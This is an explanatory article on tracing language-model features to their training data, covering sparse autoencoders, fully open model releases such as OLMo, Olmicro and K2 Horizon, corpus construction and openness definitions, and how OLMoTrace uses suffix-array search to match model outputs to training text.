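# Open training data and tracing a language model's features to their sources

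## What does it mean to trace a feature to its source?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have found internal "features" that each correspond to a recognisable property of a text, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a passage in Arabic script. These features formed while the models trained on very large collections of text, without programmers writing them in. Some researchers now try to find out which of that text is responsible for a feature, usually by studying the few models whose developers publish the training data.

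### Training and what it leaves behind

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model receives text from a huge general corpus, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's computation, to improve its predictions on that batch. Mid-training continues this process on a smaller set of curated text. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences between answers and reinforcement learning to turn the text predictor into an assistant. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given step.

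Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Their review's remedy is to reverse engineer the network in three steps: split it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations are the list of numbers that the layer's neurons output on a given token, and a direction is a fixed combination of neurons. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron can respond to several unrelated properties. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue,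 web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few properties are present at once. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" may also refer to a single neuron or a node of a circuit.

To find the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it rewrites each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features out of many:

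$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The encoder half computes each $f_i$ as a weighted sum of the activations, with negative results set to zero. The decoder half adds the directions back together. If every $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one, training minimises, on average over many tokens,

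$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where the left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero most of the time. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they examined most closely. Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic, with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

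These dictionaries of features are approximate. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An SAE also has its own training set and settings, so the source of a feature it reports may lie partly in the SAE as well as in the model's training.

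A circuit is a set of connected model components that carry out an identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found by giving the model a sentence that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

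Research on training data often studies induction heads because they are simple and easy to measure. They are a type of attention head, the unit that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A occurs again. For example, if an unusual surname followed "Inspector" on page one, an induction head makes the same surname more likely after the next "Inspector".

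### How a feature gets its label

The directions an SAE finds are numbered but unnamed. To name one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the highest-ranked ones, called its top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20. Often another language model reads the examples. *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, a 2026 paper on post-training data, describes a pipeline in which GPT-5 receives the 15 responses that most activate a feature and proposes what they have in common.

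The autoencoder in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* had 32 features, few enough for a person to check every label. Nobody can do that for millions of features, and a label based on a feature's strongest activations describes only those activations. The strongest activations of one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included references to other landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure also responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

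The more serious limit for tracing is that Templeton and colleagues took their ranked passages from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of text, rather than from Anthropic's internal training data. They also warn that such examples establish no causal link to the model's behaviour, since a feature could respond reliably to something without having any function. Even a ranking of passages from the actual training data would not show how a feature formed, because it would measure how the finished model responds. A document from the last day of training can therefore top the list for a feature that formed in the first week.

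### Three meanings of "source"

People who ask where a feature came from may be asking for any of three things:

- A textual source is a document that contains the same words as the model's output or as the text that activates the feature.
- A statistical source is a property of the corpus that goes with the feature, such as how often a word or a format occurs.
- A causal source is a document without which the feature would have been weaker, later or absent.

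In LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting mathematics, the opening command `\left(` needs a closing `\right)`. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a feature that is active between the two commands and raises the probability of the closing one.

A researcher takes a formula that activates the feature, searches the training corpus for it and finds it word for word in 4,000 sets of lecture notes. The notes are certain to match as textual sources, but the feature may have formed before the model was trained on any of them.

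She then compares ten models trained on different corpora and finds that the feature is stronger in models whose training text contains a larger share of LaTeX. That share is a statistical source, a property of the whole corpus rather than of any single document. Corpora rich in LaTeX may also be rich in computer code, which also contains many paired brackets, so she cannot tell from the comparison alone which of the two strengthens the feature.

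Finally, she retrains one of the models with the same settings but without the 4,000 lecture notes, and the feature forms at the same point in training as before. She then restores the notes and retrains without 50,000 files of XML (a data format in which opening tags need closing ones), and the feature forms much later. The XML files are a causal source, although they contain no LaTeX and neither the search nor the count would have led her to them.

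Experiments on real models have found sources that share no wording with what the model learned. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) reports that models trained on modest amounts of text learned a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", even when the training data contained no genuine instances of it. The models learned it from related constructions in the data, so it had causal sources but no textual source.

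A claim that training data caused a feature should also state what the data caused. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads in models of 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models with those samples removed or duplicated. Many of the top samples were repetitive XML and LaTeX. Removing the samples delayed or suppressed the heads during the part of training when they form, and duplicating the samples made the heads form faster. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, however, and Chen, Luo and Pan therefore call their final formation a "collective property" of the training data. The selected samples affected when the heads formed, but they are much weaker candidates for the cause of the heads' existence.

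Redundancy in the training data can also hide a feature's source. If any one of a thousand similar documents is enough to produce the feature, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them this way will conclude that none is a source. Removing all thousand may eliminate the feature, in which case the causal source is the whole set.

Everyday descriptions of tracing tools tend to mix these meanings. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported on a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a donor-funded research institute in Seattle. The tool searches for textual sources by checking whether parts of a model's answer occur in its training data. GeekWire also suggested that the tool could help with regulation by showing "which data may have shaped an AI's answer", but a match does not settle whether the data influenced the answer.

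### What a developer can release

Which kind of source a researcher can look for depends on what the developer has published. An open-weight model comes with weights that anyone can download, but without its training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and, usually, intermediate checkpoints. Each item opens a different kind of question:

| Released item | Question it opens |
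|---|---|
| Weights | Which features and circuits does the finished model contain, and what changes when one is switched off? |
| Checkpoints | When during training did a feature appear, and how suddenly? |
| Pretraining and mid-training data | Does a passage or pattern occur in the corpus, and how often? |
| Data order | Which documents came before the feature appeared, and which came after? |
| Training code | Does the feature still form if someone repeats the run with altered data? |
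| Post-training data | Which instructions, preferences or rewards strengthened or weakened a behaviour? |

Definitions of openness differ in what they include. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) says its fully open releases include training data, code, methods, checkpoints, evaluations and documentation as well as weights. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director at the institute, specified checkpoints from both pretraining and mid-training in a statement that GeekWire quoted. Ali Farhadi's definition, in an earlier statement to the US Senate on Ai2's behalf, includes data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation, but not checkpoints. None of the three explicitly mentions data order. Without that order, a researcher who knows when a feature formed still cannot tell which documents the model had trained on by then.

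### The comparison with study organisms

Biologists often choose a study organism more for what they can know about it and do to it than for its intrinsic interest. An animal bred in a laboratory has a recorded diet, age and upbringing. A wild-caught animal of the same species can be just as good for dissection, but if its brain has an unusual structure, biologists can't rule out its unrecorded experience as the cause. An open-weight model is like the wild-caught animal, because researchers can examine every weight but have no record of the text the model was trained on. A fully open model also comes with its training data, much as the laboratory animal comes with a record of its upbringing.

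To trace features to their sources, language researchers have borrowed a method from animal research called controlled rearing, in which an experimenter decides what a young animal experiences and then tests what it has learned. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) gives the example of newborn chicks raised seeing either slow-moving or fast-moving objects. Differences in how the chicks later perceive objects point to how they learn. For language models, *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) defines controlled rearing as manipulating the data while holding the model constant. Models allow a more controlled comparison than chicks because the experimenter can start again from identical initial weights and change only the text.

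The comparison with animal rearing is fair within limits. A published corpus records what a model was trained on, but a controlled rearing experiment requires changing that data, which for a large model means paying for another training run. Findings in one model also may not hold in another, just as a result in mice may not hold in humans. An induction head in a model of 14 million parameters, for example, may have a simpler history than a feature in a model thousands of times larger.

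### The claim under test

Ai2 states the case for open data most strongly in *More than open*, which calls access to pretraining data "a must have for understanding model behavior". Ai2 publishes such data and has an interest in its importance, but the claim should be judged on the research. It is too broad to test well as worded, because "understanding" covers everything from labelling a feature to explaining its origin. Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas circuit in a model whose training data is not public, and the text examples they showed for its features came from open datasets.

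A narrower version of the claim is that researchers can answer some questions about features only with the training data. The best candidates are questions about origin, such as Ai2's question about which training examples caused an unwanted behaviour seen after post-training. The claim would still fail for any of these questions that researchers could answer equally well using weights, checkpoints, a substitute corpus or a small model trained for the purpose. If researchers cannot identify the causal source even with the complete corpus, the data may be necessary but not sufficient.

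## Which models publish their training data, and how complete is it?

Few developers publish the text they train language models on, and the parts they release vary. Anyone who wants to trace a feature to its source therefore has only a few model families to choose from.

### The main releases

Pythia was the first of these families to see wide use in research. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released it in 2023 with models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the weights of the network). Their training text was the Pile, a collection of about 825 gigabytes from 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers and computer code. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, and models of different sizes trained on the same documents in the same order. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per model and published the tools to reconstruct any training batch. If a feature appears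 between two checkpoints, a researcher can list the passages the model trained on in between.

The Pythia models are now dated. Ai2's announcement *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) notes that the largest one scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and can handle only 2,048 tokens of text at once.

Ai2 released its first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. It trained them on Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens that it had published six months earlier. OLMo 2 followed from late 2024, grew to 32 billion parameters and added a separate mid-training corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The published data includes the corpora for pretraining, mid-training and a further stage that trains the model to handle long documents, as well as Dolci,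 the instructions, preferences and reinforcement learning prompts used in post-training.

Olmicro is Ai2's replacement for Pythia. It has five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints for them, saved every 1,000 training steps in most stages. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on a single server with eight graphics processors, so many university groups could retrain it. Unlike Pythia, Olmicro uses full attention in only 20% of its layers. The rest are recurrent layers, which keep a compressed running memory of the text instead of attending to each earlier token. Findings about circuits in Pythia, such as induction heads, may therefore not carry over to Olmicro.

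The largest release is K2 Horizon. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, launched it on 3 September 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's technical report, describes six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters and a total of 380 checkpoints. Four of the six were pretrained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens. These four include two pairs in which both models received identical batches. If one model in such a pair has a feature the other lacks, the pretraining text cannot explain the difference.

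| Release | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Data order | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | about 300B | 154 per model | Published, same for all sizes | None (base models only) |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B, 7B | 2T to 3T | Hundreds per model | Published | Published |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B to 32B | 4T to 6T | Published | Set by the released training code | Published |
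| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | 5.5T to 5.9T | All intermediate ones | No separate record listed | Published |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275M to 2.7B | 423B to 5.07T | 1,707 in total | No separate record listed | None (base models only) |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | 0.9B to 375B | 5T to 22T | 380 in total | No separate record listed | Pipelines to regenerate it |

A researcher may be able to recover the data order even without a published record of it. Training code usually shuffles documents with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same order from the same seed and files. The recovered order is correct only if the published files match the originals exactly.

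Three smaller projects also make their training data public. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus as other base models with public data, code and weights. Apertus (2025) has models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its developers publish scripts that rebuild the corpus from public sources. They also excluded some tokens from the training objective to discourage the model from reciting passages, so the model may not have learned to predict every word of a sentence in the corpus. The two Comma models (2025), each with 7 billion parameters, were trained on the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. EleutherAI and its partners built that corpus to find out how good a model developers can train without unlicensed text.

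The three OLMo generations are the strongest candidates in the table for tracing behaviour that arises in post-training, such as a habit of refusing certain requests. The other releases have either no post-training stage or no published post-training data.

### How Ai2 built Dolma 3

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, exists in two forms. The pool is all the cleaned text that was available for pretraining, 9.31 trillion tokens in total. The mix, at 5.93 trillion tokens, is what the models trained on. Ettinger and colleagues published both, and a researcher who searches the pool by mistake can find a document that the model never met. The mix is also more than a cut-down pool, because some sources shrank and others grew:

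| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Mix as a multiple of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14T | 4.51T | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972B | 805B | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137B | 409B | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1B | 152B | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers in LaTeX | 21.4B | 50.8B | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69B | 2.51B | 0.68 |

The web text began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl, with a cut-off at the end of 2024. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English text. That left 38.8 billion documents.

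Ettinger and colleagues then removed duplicates in three passes. First, they deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of what remained. Next, they looked for near-copies, such as an article that several sites carry with different headers and footers, and kept the most recently crawled version of each. Finally, they searched for any stretch of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once and cut repeats, keeping at least one copy. This last pass removed 14% of the text, mostly from inside documents that otherwise stayed. About one in 26 documents from the original crawl survived.

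Ai2's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, and software converted their page images and layout into plain text. A language model then checked the files for personal information. Whether a file could stay in the dataset depended on the type of document. A conference paper could name its authors and their employers because they meant it for publication, but a bank statement with the same details could not stay. This check removed 4.9% of the PDFs it covered.

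To decide the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels using scores from a small classifier. They trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions. They then used a regression on those results to find the mixture with the best predicted score. It had a larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does, and it favoured Python over Java.

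Quality determined how often a page appeared. For each topic they drew a curve $u(q)$, the number of copies of a page at quality rank $q$, where 0 is the worst page and 1 the best. The tokens that a topic contributes are then

$$T_{\text{mix}} = T_{\text{pool}} \int_0^1 u(q)\,dq, \qquad 0 \le u(q) \le 7$$

In the example curve that they show, the worst 40% of pages disappear and the best 5% appear seven times.

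Pretraining used this mix. Mid-training used a separate mix of 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 2.19 trillion, and other language models had generated more than half of it.

### What a tracer must be able to undo

Someone tracing a feature to its source works backwards through these steps, from a training batch to a document in the mix, then to the pool, and sometimes to a web page. Some steps are essential to reverse, but others hardly matter.

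The order of the documents matters most, because the source of a feature has to come before the feature in training. Olmo 3 is weaker on this point than its description suggests. Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that the released mixes are reconstructions of what they sampled during the training runs. The reconstruction covers all the tokens, but its list of documents includes any that contributed even one token, so a 200-page thesis may be on the list although the model trained on only a few pages of it.

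Some models did not see all their training data in a single order. The Olmo 3 team ran mid-training for the 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the weights. K2 Horizon's largest model combines five versions that were trained separately with reinforcement learning on different kinds of task. A complete training log for such a model would have a separate branch for each version, and a feature in the merged model might come partly from each branch.

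Repetition is nearly as important. To retrain without a page, a researcher has to delete every copy of it in the mix, and there may be seven. The pool has only one copy, so counting words or facts in the pool can give a badly wrong estimate of how often they appeared in the training data. For code and mathematics, the counts would be too low by a factor of three to four and a half on average.

Deduplication doesn't interfere with tracing a feature to the text that caused it, because the model trained only on the copies that were kept, but it does obscure who wrote the text. Suppose a newspaper printed a passage in 2015 and another site copied it in 2023 under a different header. Deduplication is likely to keep the later copy, so someone tracing the passage would find the text the model trained on but get the wrong author and date. Deduplication can also delete repeated stretches of text from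 a page, leaving the corpus version different from the live one.

A researcher tracing a feature in an existing model can work from the filtered data, because pages that the filters removed had no influence on the model. Finding out whether the feature would have formed under different filters requires the raw crawl. Ai2 published its data-processing code, so a researcher with enough storage could go back to Common Crawl and try other filters.

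### Gaps in "full" releases

Parts of a published corpus can become unavailable after release. Books3, which made up about an eighth of the Pile by size, contained the text of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate library. Its host removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The Pythia models still retain whatever they learned from those books, but a researcher now has to find an unofficial copy, with the legal risk that involves, or leave the books out of the search. A search without them can still prove that a passage was in the training data, but cannot rule it out.

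K2 Horizon's release lagged behind its announcement. At the launch, IFM's founder Eric Xing told Reuters that the release included training data and intermediate checkpoints, so that researchers could retrace the models' development. Cornelißen (2026) checked the links the next day for *K2 Horizon*, an article on a German technology site, and got an access-denied error for both datasets named on the model cards. IFM promised on the card for the flagship, one version of which is *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that checkpoints, data and training code "will be released".

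Much of this was temporary, and by November the technical report listed 68 checkpoints for the flagship and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, in five datasets with different names from those Cornelißen had tried. Researchers can read and stream one of these, Pretrain-Behaviors, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but its card is vague about the data's origins. The card states that individual subsets "may have undergone" filtering, deduplication or generation by a model, but doesn't specify which steps applied to which subsets.

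*K2-Horizon* provides the software pipelines that produced its mid-training and post-training data, but not the data itself. The missing data includes about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training text and, for the flagship, another 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. The pipelines are useful for building a similar model but are a poor substitute for the data in tracing. They rely partly on language models to write the text, so a second run will generally produce different sentences. A researcher could compare a feature with the general properties of the regenerated text, but could not find the documents that the released model had trained on. The card for the institute's previous model, *K2-V2*, also from the LLM360 project, does link to datasets for both mid-training and instruction tuning.

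Ai2 first released Dolma under its own licence, which restricted some uses, then switched in April 2024 to ODC-BY, which mainly requires attribution. The change made research easier, but this kind of open licence covers the collection and not the rights in each web page inside it, so a publisher can still object to a document years after the release. Researchers who plan to publish a tracing result may want to keep a copy of the exact corpus version, or at least a record of the documents they relied on.

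### What the definitions require

The label "open" is a poor guide to whether a model's training data is published, or how completely, because the main definitions have different requirements. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", but not the training data itself. Developers must list the public datasets and those sold by third parties, say where to get them, and describe any data they cannot share, including how they selected and filtered it.

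Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires only that providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, publish a summary of their training content, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must name the main datasets, give the approximate size of the data, and list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10% by volume. It is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, while taking trade secrets into account.

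Data information would help a researcher trace a LaTeX feature's origins more than an EU summary would. She might learn from the summary that a large archive of mathematics papers was among the top domains, but not whether a given paper was in the data, how often it occurred, or how much LaTeX the corpus contained overall. With data information, she could download the public datasets, apply the same filters and count the LaTeX commands in the result to estimate the statistical source. She could also train a similar model with and without the formulas. But she could not search any text the developer had bought or withheld, and the definition does not require the developer to publish the order of the documents.

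IFM follows a third definition, LLM360's, which *K2-Horizon* summarises as covering checkpoints from every stage, pretraining data, training logs and all code. The only training data on that list is pretraining data, which fits what IFM released. This is far more useful than data information for tracing features to their sources, but a model can meet the definition and still have learned its manners, its refusals and much of its reasoning style from unpublished text.

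### Why most developers withhold the data

Copyright is probably the main reason developers withhold their training data. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, in February 2023, named Books3 as one of the training sources. That July, a group of writers including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta and cited the paper's list of sources. The paper on Llama 2, published later the same month, described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available text. The lawsuit may not have influenced that wording, but a developer that publishes its training data gives copyright claimants a list of the works it used.

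One way to avoid lawsuits is to train on text that carries little legal risk, as Comma's developers did. They found that Comma performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and 2, which had trained with similar amounts of computation. However, those models date from 2023, and Comma's eight terabytes of text is small compared with what current developers use. Ai2 takes a less strict approach with its PDFs. Its crawler identifies itself, obeys websites' instructions to crawlers and does not bypass paywalls. This respects the wishes of sites that state them, but it is not the same as having each author's permission.

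Privacy is a better argument against training on certain documents than against publishing a corpus. If a bank statement is too sensitive to publish, developers shouldn't train a model on it either, since the model might repeat it. Ai2's removal of such files before training doesn't hinder tracing, because the model wasn't trained on them. Privacy is harder to reconcile with tracing when a developer trains on users' conversations. The developer cannot publish them, and a description of them would not let anyone find the conversation behind a behaviour.

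In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI gave two other reasons for withholding details of how it built the dataset, namely competition and the safety implications of large models. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) responds to the competitive argument by pointing out how much duplicated work secrecy causes. By the institute's internal estimate, exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, and other laboratories repeat much of it when nobody publishes the results. This is a good argument for a funder of public research, but it gives a company no reason to share results it paid for with its rivals.

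Xing told Reuters that K2 Horizon was meant to show that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". IFM's own tests partly support this. Its flagship model beat four open-weight competitors on a test of tool use and ranked first or second among them on most agentic and coding tests, but it lagged on expert-level science questions. These results show that a well-funded institute can publish its data and still build a strong model, but not whether a commercial laboratory could do so without losing its lead.

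The safety argument for withholding training data is weakest for developers that have already released their weights. Anyone can misuse such a model without the corpus, most of which usually comes from the public web. The argument is stronger for specialised data, such as detailed instructions for dangerous laboratory work, which a developer could withhold while publishing the rest. Ai2 says its open releases have helped outside researchers find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge that would have stayed hidden in a closed model. Developers may also keep their data secret to avoid exposing such flaws, though they are unlikely to give this as a reason.

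### How few institutions supply these models

Few institutions release traceable models, so changes at one can affect the whole field. In March 2026, GeekWire reported that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, were leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether philanthropic money was best spent on keeping pace with companies. GeekWire later found that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft by May. They included Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led the OLMo work, and six of the 30 core contributors listed in the Olmo 3 paper, among them Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld.

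Ai2's main source of funding was changing at the same time. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in 2014. He also left instructions for a foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and is now Ai2's main funder. The foundation now funds individual proposals instead of an overall annual budget. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, it will probably favour practical applications over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the foundation said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same".

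Public and corporate money partly offsets this. The US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia have committed $152 million over five years to open models for science, including $77 million from Nvidia. A computing cluster funded by the project began operating in May 2026, according to Ai2, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, returned to lead research on the models. Olmicro, released six months later, shows that the institute still publishes complete training runs. Its largest model is less than a tenth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model, although Ai2 designed the suite to be small.

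The computing cost of a mid-sized open model is modest by industry standards. Ettinger and colleagues put it at about $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which took 56 days on 1,024 processors. That figure excludes most salaries and all earlier failed experiments. Tracing features in models ten times larger currently depends on IFM, whose release Reuters described as part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI. Researchers working at that scale therefore rely on one government's reasons for funding the work, and they would have to regenerate the release's mid-training data themselves.

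## How are a model's words matched to trillions of training tokens?

The simplest use of a published corpus is to search it for the words a model has just written. Ai2 launched a tool for this, OLMoTrace, in April 2025. A user of Ai2's public chat site clicks a button under an answer, and a few seconds later the tool highlights parts of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them. For the largest model at launch, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches the data from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, which comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. That is too much text to read in a few seconds, so the tool relies on an index that Ai2 built in advance.

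### A sorted index

The index comes from infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (*Infini-gram*, 2024) designed to count how often a phrase of any length occurs in a corpus. Infini-gram uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given token to the end of the corpus, so there are as many suffixes as tokens. The suffix array lists the position where each suffix starts, with the suffixes sorted alphabetically.

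Take a corpus of twelve words: "the old ferry left the harbour and the old dog left early". Its suffixes sort like this:

| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | and the old dog left early |
| 2 | 10 | dog left early |
| 3 | 12 | early |
| 4 | 3 | ferry left the harbour and … |
| 5 | 6 | harbour and the old dog … |
| 6 | 11 | left early |
| 7 | 4 | left the harbour and the … |
| 8 | 9 | old dog left early |
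| 9 | 2 | old ferry left the harbour … |
| 10 | 5 | the harbour and the old … |
| 11 | 8 | the old dog left early |
| 12 | 1 | the old ferry left the … |

Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other in the sorted list. Only the suffixes at ranks 11 and 12 begin with "the old", so the phrase occurs twice. Infini-gram finds these suffixes by comparing the phrase with the suffix in the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain a match, and repeating the process on the other half. This takes at most four comparisons for twelve suffixes and about 40 for a trillion. The real index sorts tokens by their ID numbers instead of their spelling, but the search works the same way.

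The array stores only positions, at five bytes each, and the text takes another two bytes per token. At seven bytes per token, the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct needs about 32 terabytes, which fits on the 40 terabytes of solid-state disk that Ai2 uses. The older approach stored a table of counts for every phrase up to a fixed length. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases would take 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to look up longer phrases. Infini-gram's whole index for the same corpus, including the text, takes 10 terabytes.

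### One lookup for each starting position

Suppose a model trained on the twelve words writes "the old dog left the harbour". For each word in this sentence, OLMoTrace has to find how far the text from that word onwards matches the corpus. The method in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) needs only a single search for each starting word, instead of searching for "the", then "the old", then "the old dog", and so on until there are no more hits.

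They search for the whole remaining sentence, although it probably isn't in the corpus. The search then ends where the sentence would go in the sorted list, which here is between rank 11, "the old dog left early", and rank 12, "the old ferry left the…". The sentence shares its first four words with the suffix above and its first two with the suffix below, so the longest match is "the old dog left".

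No suffix elsewhere in the list can match more words. If one began with the same five words as the sentence, it would belong to a block of suffixes that all begin with those words. The sentence's place in the list would be inside that block or at its edge, so at least one of its two neighbours would begin with them too.

Repeating the search from each word gives six matches:

| Starts at | Longest match | Ends at word | Kept |
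|---|---|---|---|
| the | the old dog left | 4 | Yes |
| old | old dog left | 4 | No |
| dog | dog left | 4 | No |
| left | left the harbour | 6 | Yes |
| the | the harbour | 6 | No |
| harbour | harbour | 6 | No |

Four of these are the tail of a longer match. To remove them, OLMoTrace goes through the list in order and keeps a match only if it ends later than the last one it kept. It also rejects matches that run past a full stop or line break, or that begin or end partway through a word.

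Matching an answer of $L$ tokens against a corpus of $N$ tokens takes work proportional to $L \log N$, compared with $L^2 N$ for scanning the corpus for every possible span. The searches for different starting positions are independent, so they can run at the same time.

### Choosing what to show

A typical answer still has many matches at this point, and a lot of them are everyday phrases. OLMoTrace ranks them by what Liu, Blanton and colleagues call span unigram probability, which is the product of each token's share of the training data:

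$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_{t \,\in\, \text{span}} \frac{\text{count}(t)}{N}$$

In the twelve-word corpus, "the" has a share of 3/12, "old" and "left" have 2/12 each, and "dog" and "harbour" have 1/12 each. Multiplying the shares gives "the old dog left" a score of 1/1,728 and "left the harbour" a score of 1/288. A low score means a span is long, contains rare words, or both. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. That is one span for the six-word sentence ("the old dog left") and 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues first ranked spans by length alone, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

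For each remaining span, the tool retrieves up to 10 documents, chosen at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight, which can be misleading. If both spans in the example had passed the filter, they would have merged at the word "left", and the highlight would have covered the whole sentence. But that sentence does not occur in the corpus, and it is wrong, since it was the ferry that left the harbour. Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, a guide to the tool, mentions that there may be no single document that contains an entire highlighted span.

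Finally, OLMoTrace sorts the documents with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s to score how well a document $D$ fits a query $Q$. Its standard form is

$$\text{score}(D,Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} \text{IDF}(q)\,\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(q,D)$ is how often the query word $q$ occurs in the document, and $\text{IDF}(q)$ gives more weight to words that few documents contain. The fraction levels off as $f$ grows, so the twentieth use of a word adds much less than the first. The ratio of the document's length $|D|$ to the average length, $\text{avgdl}$, keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they contain more words. Both $k_1$ and $b$ are constants.

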